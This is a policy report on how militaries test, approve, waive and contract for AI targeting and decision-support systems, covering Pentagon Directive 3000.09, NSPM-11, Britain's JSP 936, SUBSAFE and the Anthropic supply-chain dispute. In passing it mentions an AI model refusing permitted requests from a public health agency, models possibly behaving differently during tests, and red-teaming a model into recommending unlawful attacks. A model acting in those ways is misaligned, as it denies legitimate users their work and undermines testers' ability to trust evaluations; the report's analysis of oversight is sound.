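The Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons more strictly under Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and rewritten as the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a covered weapon before formal development begins, and a similar panel must approve it again before fielding. The reviewers look for evidence of realistic testing and for a way to limit or stop the weapon when it goes wrong. Later software changes require regression tests, which check that they haven't broken something that used to work.

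These officials outrank any programme manager and can refuse approval, but few weapons seem to have reached them. Michael Horowitz, the official responsible for the policy, confirmed in FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp* that no part of the department had ever triggered the complete review before the 2023 rewrite. Afterwards, the department refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the review has since been used or has stopped any weapon.

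The directive's definitions keep many systems from going before the panel. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a person has selected, and some supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden attack. According to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026), one gap is that the military fields some weapons as semi-autonomous even though they can operate autonomously. Changing a setting could then turn an exempt weapon into a covered one.

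The vehicle spotter would also escape review, because an analyst decides what to propose. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. The review would then cover the stage where many of the consequential errors occur. But three of the Pentagon's busiest officials could not examine every monthly update. They could approve the first version and its test plan, then have an independent tester clear later versions against that plan.

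The boundary will matter more if practice changes. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, covers targeting doctrine that the US military revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future in which AI "initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas people initiate them now. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

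The directive itself lets the Deputy Secretary waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", as Breaking Defense notes, but not the legal review. Having to ask the department's second most senior official is a fairly demanding requirement, and it makes a specific official responsible for the waiver. But "urgent" is a weak limit, because almost any need could qualify in a department whose staff have orders to approach risk as if they were at war.

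### NSPM-11 and the bills in Congress

In June 2026 President Trump gave the department testing duties that the Barrier Removal Board has no evident power to waive, because the president outranks the board. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires national security agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to carry out rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) interprets the memorandum as a departure from the administration's earlier guidance.

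The memorandum imposes this duty but sets no threshold and names nobody who may refuse a system. It also orders agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available "without delay", and gives no rule for cases where testing would cause a delay. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* argues that such a standard needs to be backed by independent evaluation, and that Congress should write its main elements into law.

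Much therefore depends on the documents that were supposed to follow. Liang dates the signature to 5 June, which would have given the Secretary of War until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. No new version had appeared in public reporting by early December. The department could have issued one without publishing it, and Congress's defence committees may know more, since a 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify them within 30 days of a change. Until a new version is made public, outsiders can assess only the 2023 version. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that it contains no specific testing protocols for AI.

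The common test methods were due on 3 October, 120 days after signature, as was a companion strategy on AI risk and assurance. The Pentagon, acting through the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence had to send the methods to two White House officials for review before publication "where appropriate". They could therefore meet the deadline without publishing the methods. Common methods would help, because two agencies could compare results and a supplier could not choose the easiest test. But someone would still have to decide how many false marks from the spotter are too many, because the methods only cover how to measure them.

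NSPM-11 contains a well-designed waiver for suppliers who break the memorandum's policies, but it does not cover missing tests. An agency may keep working with such a supplier for at most a year, and the head of the agency must personally report each exception in writing within 30 days. The President could extend the same terms to testing with one paragraph.

Congress has so far legislated more about who tests military AI than about the review that can stop a deployment. Besides the clause on DOT&E's budget, the 2026 act required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop a department-wide framework for assessing AI models, due in 2027. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 act goes further. According to Liang, it would put the review in Directive 3000.09 into statute, with criteria for testing. It would also require DOT&E to ensure that covered systems work in realistic conditions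 against adversaries who adapt, and the Pentagon to keep a repository of failures and near misses. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its directive but leave most of the detail to the department.

If Congress wrote the review into statute, the Barrier Removal Board could not set it aside. But DOT&E would still need the staff to carry it out, and the Senate committee proposed this extra work in the same year that the Pentagon asked to cut the office's budget again.

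Another part of the Senate draft could weaken the tester's independence. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the draft would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own operational test authority. Project Agincourt, Hegseth's effort to establish a similar command by October 2027, already relies on one task force for operational testing, training and deployment. This arrangement brings testers close to users, which helps them design realistic trials, but it could also make one commander responsible for both the test result and the deployment date.

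Support in Congress for the command looked tenuous in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. But the command may not need that support. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo in which the project's leaders wrote that the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress passes no law.

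### Britain's directive and Article 36

The British Ministry of Defence put its main rules for AI into one directive, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024. It covers AI from initial planning through use in service. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess and record ethical risks. Higher risks need approval from more senior people.

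JSP 936 is stronger than the Pentagon's 2021 memo because British staff must follow it and it makes particular people answerable. However, it sets no common acceptable failure rate, so each team has to argue that its system is dependable enough for its purpose. The responsible officer also belongs to the organisation that wants the system, and the directive is only policy, not law.

British military aviation has a more independent arrangement, set up after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found it full of errors, partly because the people who prepared it assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe. The ministry then created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft. JSP 936 creates no such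 regulator for AI, although software that flies an aircraft would still come under the aviation rules.

International law adds another check. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. This check leaves less room for waivers than the others, because a ministry cannot waive the underlying law in an emergency. It is weaker on independence, because each state reviews its own weapons. The treaty does not prescribe a method or require states to publish their results.

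The legal review also has a narrower purpose than a safety test. A weapon is unlawful by nature if, for example, nobody can direct it at a specific military target, but a weapon that works badly may still be lawful if its users keep to conditions in which it works well. Government lawyers therefore need to know how a system behaves in its expected use, and for a machine-learned system they can hardly learn this without test results.

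Model evaluations can inform the review if they measure what the lawyers need to know. For the spotter, they need to know how many of its marks are right on a real road, and how many of the wrong ones analysts miss at wartime speed. Overall accuracy on the test set would mislead them. The results of a red team's attempts to make a language model recommend unlawful attacks would also be useful. A general benchmark in mathematics or programming would be almost no help with these questions.

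A failure rate alone cannot settle whether an attack is lawful, because that also depends on the target, the expected civilian harm and the attacker's precautions. Lawyers can use the evidence to set conditions, such as using the spotter only in daylight and with a second analyst. In its 2006 guide, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to review a weapon again after a significant modification, and retraining a model could easily count as one. Decision-support software raises a further difficulty because states can argue that a program that only recommends targets is not a weapon, means or method of warfare.

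### SUBSAFE

The US Navy built a gate with all four features after the submarine Thresher sank during deep-diving trials on 10 April 1963, killing 129 people. The Navy's inquiry thought a pipe joint had probably failed and let in seawater, though some later analysts blame an electrical fault. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told the House Science Committee in 2003 that during Thresher's last period in the shipyard, workers had inspected 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with a new ultrasonic method, but only as long as this did not delay the vessel. They found 14% of those substandard. If the rest were no better, the submarine went to sea with about 420 bad joints.

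The Navy started the SUBSAFE programme within months. It covers only the parts that keep water out or allow a submarine to surface. The programme manager controls the money and the schedule. Engineers outside the programme, called the technical authority, decide which designs and repairs are acceptable, and the manager may choose only among those. A separate safety office audits the work and the records. If the record for a weld is missing, the Navy treats the weld as unproven, even if it is sound. A manager who wants an exception has to ask the technical authority, which has no deadline of its own.

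Sullivan told the committee that the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, and only one afterwards. That was Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. It had no SUBSAFE certification because the Navy had postponed the full work required for it to get the submarine back to sea sooner. Nobody has established why Scorpion sank, so the loss does not prove that the postponement was fatal.

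The comparison slightly overstates SUBSAFE's effect. Many of the 16 were early, primitive boats. Of the three submarines the Navy lost in peacetime between 1945 and 1963, one sank after a battery explosion and one after a collision. Only the third, Thresher, may have sunk from the kind of failure that SUBSAFE guards against, and one case is too few to estimate a rate. Designs and training have also improved. Still, the Navy has not lost a certified submarine in six decades, even though its programme managers had budgets and schedules to meet.

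The technical half of SUBSAFE transfers poorly to AI. An inspector can measure a pipe joint, which stays much the same until somebody works on it. Inspectors have no comparable way to measure a model's judgement, and a supplier may replace the model a month later. SUBSAFE also doesn't cover most of what a submarine does. In 2005, the submarine San Francisco hit an undersea mountain at high speed, killing one sailor. The crew got it back to the surface, but SUBSAFE had never covered the navigation that led to the collision.

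An army could copy this division of authority for software, since it doesn't depend on anything specific to hardware. The programme manager would keep the budget and the schedule, while engineers outside the programme decided which versions of the spotter were fit to propose targets. The Navy has made a start by writing related requirements for the computerised steering of its newer submarines, though steering is a much more stable task than interpreting a battlefield. An army could also copy SUBSAFE's narrow scope by certifying only the functions that might get someone killed and letting developers change the map display whenever they liked.

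### Waivers in wartime

A deployment threshold written in peacetime relies on a guess about how much harm delay will cause. If a new enemy drone starts killing ten soldiers a week, a countermeasure that has finished half its trials may be worth using, but a threshold with no exceptions would prohibit it. Such a threshold also encourages evasion. Commanders can call a deployment an experiment, or describe an autonomous weapon as semi-autonomous, and then nobody records that evidence was missing. A legal process for granting exceptions would at least leave a signed record.

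The Patriot case shows what a good waiver might have added. The Army had reason to field the newest version early because it expected ballistic missile attacks. A waiver would have had to list the known weaknesses, including the unreliable identification of friendly aircraft. It could then have required any battery without contact with its headquarters to hold fire on aircraft unless it was under attack. That rule might have saved two of the three airmen, because the battery that shot down the Tornado was working without its full communications.

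Exceptions can pile up and become dangerous. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia found that NASA had granted waivers for more than 3,000 of the roughly 4,200 shuttle components whose failure could destroy the vehicle and its crew. Each waiver may have looked reasonable when NASA granted it, but more than a third had gone unreviewed for ten years. The board recommended an independent technical authority with the sole power to grant waivers from technical standards, and cited SUBSAFE as one of its models.

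Wartime waivers for AI need a somewhat different arrangement, because a technical authority cannot judge how badly troops need a weapon. The request should come from the commander whose forces would use the system, not from the supplier or the programme manager. The tester should attach an opinion that nobody else may edit. A senior official outside the programme, such as the Deputy Secretary, would then decide and sign. The waiver should cover one task and one unit, and expire on a fixed date.

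It should also state the risk as a number. Suppose the spotter has passed 300 trials without a failure and the threshold is 3,000. By the rule of three, its failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. At that rate, a unit making 20 proposals a day for 30 days would get about six wrong targets among 600 proposals. Having to sign for six wrong targets would make the official consider the risk more carefully than a phrase like "manageable risk" would, and the official might agree only if a second analyst checked every proposal.

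Use under the waiver can also provide the missing evidence. If the unit establishes what each of those 600 targets really was and finds no errors, the spotter has 900 clean trials and the upper bound on its error rate falls to 1 in 300. After 135 days without an error, it has 3,000 clean trials and no longer needs a waiver. These figures assume that the trials are independent, and a new version would have to start again. An error would suspend the waiver until the tester had investigated it.

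A ministry could keep waivers scarce by capping the number in force, say at five. Anyone who wanted a sixth would have to finish the tests on one of the other systems or persuade the minister to raise the cap. The minister would probably raise it in a large war, and should have to tell the legislature when that happens. Some requirements should have no waiver. Directive 3000.09 already allows none for the legal review, and the Senate committee's draft would categorically ban AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

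The procedure must also be fast, or commanders will ignore it. An officer whose base is under attack cannot wait for the Deputy Secretary to review a file. The rules could let that officer grant a 72-hour waiver, provided the tester is told the same day. The waiver would lapse after 72 hours unless the Deputy Secretary signed it.

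## What contractors and AI companies can be held to

A gate binds the officials who field a system, while the company that built it is bound by its contract. The company does much of the testing itself before government testers see the product. How thoroughly it tests depends largely on when it gets paid and what it loses if the product fails.

### Why a supplier tests too little

When an army pays on delivery, each month of testing costs its supplier money. If the software later fails, troops and civilians suffer most of the harm, while the supplier may only have to pay for repairs and lose some future sales.

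In the earlier example, where each month of delay meant a loss of 1 unit and a failure meant a loss of 40, the best wait was two to three months. Suppose the supplier also loses 1 unit for each month of delay but bears only a tenth of the harm from a failure, or 4 units. The first month of testing halves the 20% chance of failure. This reduces the supplier's expected loss from failure by only 0.4 units, less than the 1 unit it loses from the delay. The supplier therefore delivers at once, and the total expected loss is 8 units instead of 4.

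The army could withhold part of the price, W, and pay it only if its own tester passes the software. For a second month of testing to be worthwhile, a faulty delivery must cost the supplier at least 20 units. If the tester catches a share q of serious faults, the army needs

q × W + (1 − q) × 4 = 20

If the tester catches nine faults in ten, the army only has to withhold about 22 units. If the tester catches only three in ten, the army has to withhold about 57, and few companies can put that much at risk. Making payment depend on passing tests therefore works best when the army has already paid for a good test.

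A supplier that wants more business has a further reason to be careful, but only if customers notice its failures. Competition can also discourage care, because under the Pentagon's 30-day rule for new models, a company that tests for longer may lose the sale. Companies themselves have also pressed for speed. Goussac and Boulanin report that in 2024 Palantir and Anduril began forming a consortium that promised the US government a more efficient way to buy weapons and other technology.

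### A contract for the vehicle spotter

Suppose an army is buying the vehicle spotter and wants at most about one in 1,000 proposed targets to be wrong. The supplier can't fairly be held responsible for analysts it doesn't employ, so its requirement should cover only the software.

The army can work backwards from the error rate it will accept. Suppose that on the earlier road, with 100 carriers among 10,000 vehicles, the software marks 95 of the carriers and one other vehicle. If analysts catch nine in ten wrong marks, about one in 1,000 of the proposals they pass on will be wrong. To reach that rate, the contract has to limit false marks to about 1 in 10,000 vehicles that aren't carriers. That is 200 times stricter than the 2% in the earlier example, and the army may learn from the bids that nobody can meet it.

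| Term | Sample clause | How the army checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Testable requirement | In daylight video from the named region, the software shall mark at least 95% of armoured carriers and no more than 1 in 10,000 other vehicles. | A tester runs it on hidden images of 1,000 carriers and 47,500 other vehicles, using each vehicle once. It passes with up to 38 misses and one false mark. |
| Access for testers | The supplier shall install every version on the army's test computers. Testers whom the army names may run it without the supplier present. | The tester records when each version arrived and whether it ran. |
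| Test data | The supplier shall hand over the results of every test it ran, including failed ones. The army owns the results of its own tests and may share them within the government. | An auditor compares the supplier's computer logs with the results it handed over. |
| Notice of changes | The supplier shall give 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its training data or its settings. No change takes effect until the army accepts it in writing. | Each week, staff compare the digital fingerprint of the fielded model with that of the tested one. |
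| Payment | The army shall pay 60% of the price on delivery and 40% when the version passes. | The finance office pays the 40% only against the tester's signed report. |
| Liability | If the supplier knew of a fault and did not report it, it shall refund that version and pay for the correction. | Investigators compare the supplier's internal fault records with its reports. |
| Failure reports | The supplier shall report any fault that could cause a false mark within 72 hours of learning of it, even if another customer found it. | An auditor reads the supplier's fault records every three months. |

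The pass mark allows for a good supplier's bad luck. A supplier whose software wrongly marks only one other vehicle in 100,000, ten times better than the contract requires, would meet the false-mark limit about 92% of the time. A test with 30,000 vehicles and no false marks allowed would give the army the same assurance, but this supplier would fail it one time in four. The limit on misses is 38 instead of 50 because software that misses slightly more than 5% of carriers could easily miss 50 or fewer in a sample of 1,000.

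A digital fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from the model's file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. The check works only if the army has the file. If the spotter runs on the supplier's servers, army staff can send it the same images every week and look for different answers, but will miss many small changes. An army that buys AI as a service should pay for a copy on government computers or accept that it cannot fully check this clause.

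The liability clause matters because American courts give military suppliers considerable protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned after a helicopter crash, the Supreme Court set three conditions under which a supplier escapes state-law liability for a design defect. The government must have approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment must have met them, and the supplier must have warned the government of any dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. The last condition gives a company a reason to report the dangers it knows about, but only the contract can make it look for others.

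Reporting has a similar problem, because a company that expects punishment for every fault will record fewer of them. The sample clause makes the supplier pay only for known faults it did not report. The Pentagon may eventually have less choice about this term because of a Senate bill on incident reporting by its large AI suppliers, which The Vanguard USA mentions in *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

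These clauses would raise the price, and withholding the 40% would be hardest on small companies. The army can reduce the burden by paying in stages, for example after the laboratory trials and again after the trials with analysts. It also needs staff to use the rights it has bought, because an audit clause is worth little if the testing office has lost most of its people.

### SIPRI's recommendations

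Goussac and Boulanin found that states are buying military AI faster by working more closely with suppliers, fielding early versions and then improving them, and trying new ways of getting assurance. They think all three methods could also make procurement more responsible. A conversation with a supplier, for example, can reveal whether the army needs AI at all, but the supplier may use the conversation to shape the requirement around its own product.

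They first recommend that states write their legal duties and AI principles into the procurement process, starting with the requirements. The contract should then set out what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is responsible for which failures. Next, they want governments to publish their expectations of suppliers, including acceptable error rates, documents and test protocols. A company that knows the standard in advance can design for it, which is cheaper than changing a finished product. They also want states to discuss procurement in international forums on military AI.

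They insist that a buyer be able to test a supplier's claims, either with its own experts or through a trusted third party. The British Ministry of Defence began piloting such testing in November 2025. Its AI Model Arena, developed with the British company Advai, compares models on the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security.

The recommendations are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Goussac and Boulanin worked from public documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and could not establish how governments apply their principles when they buy quickly. They do not show that states with better contracts have had fewer failures. The Pentagon's record also gives reason for caution. Its 2022 plan for responsible AI called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring and remedies for systems that turn out to breach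 its principles. Four years later, the compulsory clause in its AI strategy instead concerns what the department may do with a model.

### Records of models, versions and datasets

The department has been stricter about AI that helps write software. Kirsten Davies, its chief information officer, approved an instruction called "Accelerated Mission Software" on 31 August 2026, and it took effect on 8 September. MeriTalk reports that development teams must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software. This record goes into the software's evidence package and resembles the list of components that many software buyers already require.

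Suppose the department discovers that a coding model often omits a safety check. With these records, it could find every program the model helped write instead of having to search all its software or wait for failures.

The instruction also makes developers fully accountable for AI-generated code. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. For proprietary software, teams may use only AI services that guarantee by contract that they won't train public or outside models on government data, and that let designated authorities audit their use.

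These rules cover the tools that developers use, which may not include the product itself. If a supplier used a coding model to write the spotter's map display, the record would have to list that model. The images used to train the spotter to recognise carriers might fall outside the rules, because they were not used to generate or test its code. A complete record also does not show that anything works. Still, the rules would need little rewording to cover a targeting model's training data, and a contract could cover it now.

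### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

The best-documented contract dispute about military AI began over limits on its use. Both sides accept the main facts, which the US District Court for the Northern District of California sets out in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. Anthropic's terms allowed work such as analysing foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. While these limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

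That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei explained the company's position in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and he offered to help the department switch suppliers.

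Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

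A supply-chain-risk designation lets the government exclude a company's products because somebody might use them for sabotage or spying. Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws in early March. The department's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from its systems within 180 days, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The order also barred contractors from using them in their work for the department.

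On 9 March, Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that Anthropic did not fit this definition. She noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. In her view, the department could still choose another vendor.

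The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the government on 25 September. Its case concerned the other law, which covers "any person" who might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that good intentions made no difference. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

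Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit on 13 October to reconsider its decision. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted from three earlier cases that the full court would probably rehear the dispute. Until it rules otherwise, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work. The decision does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government.

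The Pentagon meanwhile reached agreements with several other AI companies in May. Hegseth's January order would have required "any lawful use" terms in any contract for their services. A limit has little effect when only one of several capable suppliers insists on it, so one company's refusal changed who supplied the models but probably not what the department could do with them.

### Who should set the limits

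The government's argument starts from democratic control. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company". Voters can remove a president but have no say over Anthropic's board. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, also argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold or alter a critical tool creates an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

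The practical worry has some basis. In 2025 Anthropic's ordinary commercial model refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and Judge Lin found no sign of malice or negligence. But an army in combat might not have time for a fix, and if it used ten models with ten sets of rules, its officers would struggle to remember what each model allowed.

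Anthropic replies that it knows how its models fail and should not have to sell them for uses it considers unsafe. It accepted that the department makes military decisions and said it had never objected to a particular operation. The Vanguard USA reports that Anthropic argues in its petition for rehearing that the D.C. Circuit's reading makes almost every government contractor a potential supply chain risk. A supplier that fears such a designation may also not disclose a weakness in its model, which would harm safety whatever one thinks of Anthropic's limits.

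Judge Lin found that the limits on Claude Gov were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically, had no access to the deployed model and could not see how the department used it. The D.C. Circuit majority instead emphasised the refusals that Anthropic trains into Claude, and thought the department could reasonably fear more of them. Contract terms could reduce that fear. Testers can give each version the tasks that the contract permits and count the refusals, and the clause on notice of changes keeps an untested version out of service. A supporter of the designation could correctly answer that tests don't reliably find hidden behaviour, but that problem applies to every company's models.

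An "any lawful use" clause also permits the military to use a model without showing that the model is reliable. The vehicle spotter could be lawful and permitted and still be wrong two times in three. Anthropic's prohibitions weren't evidence of reliability either, since a company can prohibit a use that its model would handle well and allow one that it would handle badly.

Anthropic's limits on autonomous warfare and surveillance also have different grounds. Its objection to autonomous warfare rested largely on reliability, so test results could in principle remove it. A contract could bar the department from letting the model select and engage targets by itself until a government tester has passed that version for that task. The government would then make the decision, and the testing would address the company's main technical concern. Test results could not settle the objection to surveillance,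 because a model that tracks citizens without error may be more objectionable than one that makes mistakes. Legislators should decide that question, since they could change what "lawful" means for every supplier at once.

"Any lawful use" is a looser limit than it may sound, because the department can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09 without breaking a statute. A supplier that relies on the directive as a safeguard should write the directive's testing requirements into the contract.

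### What NSPM-11 requires of suppliers

In June, while the lawsuits were under way, President Trump made part of the government's position general policy. His memorandum NSPM-11 tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which American forces depend. A company also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House's summary, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), links the policy to a fear of depending on a single vendor.

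The rule on modifications is good for testing because it stops a supplier from making earlier results obsolete with an unannounced change to the model. The ban on disabling is harder to assess. Suppose the spotter's supplier discovers that its latest version marks ambulances as carriers. With a remote off switch, the supplier could stop the errors within minutes, but it could also leave a unit without the spotter in the middle of a battle. The White House chose to keep that decision with the government. The contract should then name an officer whom the supplier can reach at any hour and who has the power to suspend the software, which the memorandum does not require.

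Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. The policies require reliability and rigorous testing as well as compliance with the rules on modifications, so in principle a company that kept delivering unreliable models could lose its contracts just as one that kept the ability to switch its models off could. An agency can terminate for default, when the company has broken the contract and may owe damages, or for convenience, which requires no fault but usually obliges the government to pay for work already done.

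The Council on Foreign Relations calls termination the backstop for the ban on "kill switches". Termination is slow, since the Pentagon allowed 180 days for removing Anthropic's products. It also hurts the customer, who loses the tool. An official with no replacement ready will be reluctant to terminate a contract over a failed test, and the company will know that. To strengthen the government's bargaining position, the memorandum orders agencies to revise their buying processes so that they can take models from several vendors. Withholding 40% of a payment is a more credible threat than termination because it is milder.

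Nobody outside the government can enforce the memorandum, because it creates no rights that a court would uphold. Its effect on suppliers depends on the clauses agencies write into their contracts.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a voluntary accord on the safety of frontier models. It fits on one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes its four commitments. Each company will

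- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work;
- work with an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing;
- appoint an independent committee of its board to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

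The external auditor is the most useful part of the accord, because companies have so far done much of their own safety testing. But the auditor checks whether a company's controls operate as the company intended, so weak controls could still pass. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets no common test method or auditor. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, who may depend on it for further work.

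None of the four commitments mentions military or classified work, though a generous reading could include it, since "deployment" has no stated exception. In practice, an auditor needs a security clearance and the government's permission to examine a classified system, and the companies cannot grant either. The companies themselves may know little about how their models are used on these systems. Claude Gov records risk scores for the requests that users type, but Anthropic cannot see those scores. An auditor who inspected every control at Anthropic's offices would learn almost nothing about how officers use the model on a secret network.

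The auditor could still examine the training of the commercial models that companies adapt for military use. That might reveal a general fault, such as a tendency to behave differently during tests. It would not show how often a model confuses a bus with a troop carrier, and the findings may not hold for a version the company has retrained for national security users.

The accord also carries no penalty. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing", and a signatory that drops its auditor will break no law. The signatories acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law one day. The Pentagon could act sooner by making them terms of its contracts. It could require each supplier to use an auditor the department has cleared and approved, let that auditor examine the military version, and send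 the full report to the government's testers. A supplier that knowingly gave false information to obtain payment could then owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government.

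## What can be disclosed inside a state, and to whom

A good contract gives an army the supplier's test results and fault records, but it gives no one else a way to check whether the army acted on them. If the army fielded the vehicle spotter after 300 trials instead of the required 3,000, the legislature and the public might never find out, so someone outside the chain of command needs enough information to notice.

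Transparency here means giving a named audience information with which it can check a claim. People often confuse it with explainability, publicity or accountability.

A model is explainable if people can work out why it gave a particular answer. If a model that spots trucks in pictures highlighted the part of the picture that made it mark a truck, an analyst could check that mark, but a senator would still not know how often the marks are wrong. Testers can measure that error rate even if nobody can explain the model's answers.

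The Pentagon tells the public how many people use GenAI.mil, which does not help anyone judge whether the models are safe. A closed briefing on error rates would be more transparent, though very few people would hear it.

Officials are accountable if they have to answer for a decision and can lose something over it. Transparency makes accountability easier but does not guarantee it, because an inquiry can describe every mistake without anyone losing their post.

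### Who needs to see what

The table applies this to the vehicle spotter. Each cell gives what the audience could check, then what an enemy could learn from that audience's copy. An enemy would have to steal the first three copies but can read the public one.

| Information | Commanders | Inspectors general and auditors | Legislators in closed session | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Whether they may use the spotter for a task. *Enemy:* the limits on its use. | Whether staff followed the rules. *Enemy:* which rules staff break. | Whether secret rules fit the law. *Enemy:* what those rules allow. | Whether a rule exists and when it changed. *Enemy:* the general approach. |
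| Test method | Whether the trials resembled their own war. *Enemy:* conditions nobody tried. | Whether testers kept to the plan. *Enemy:* the hidden test scenes. | Whether the tester was independent and had enough time. *Enemy:* the scale of the trials. | Whether the method could have found serious faults. *Enemy:* the kind of trial, without the scenes. |
| Aggregate results | How far to trust a mark. *Enemy:* how the spotter does in each setting. | Whether the totals match the raw records. *Enemy:* the result for every scene. | Whether the spotter met its threshold. *Enemy:* its overall quality. | Whether each version passed. *Enemy:* that the army trusts it. |
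| Known failure modes | When to switch the spotter off. *Enemy:* how to hide a carrier. | Whether engineers corrected each fault. *Enemy:* how to hide a carrier, and why it works. | Whether serious faults remain. *Enemy:* what kind of weakness to look for. | How many serious faults remain, and for how long. *Enemy:* that weaknesses exist. |
| Waivers | Which evidence their version lacks. *Enemy:* which unit to deceive. | Whether the stated reasons were true. *Enemy:* what testers have yet to try. | Whether exceptions have become routine. *Enemy:* which programmes are in a hurry. | How many waivers are in force, who signed them and when they end. *Enemy:* roughly how rushed the army is. |
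| Incidents | What to watch for. *Enemy:* which trick worked. | Whether units left anything out. *Enemy:* the full sequence of events. | Whether the same fault keeps coming back. *Enemy:* which faults persist. | Whether the army admits harm and corrects its cause. *Enemy:* little about events it saw itself. |

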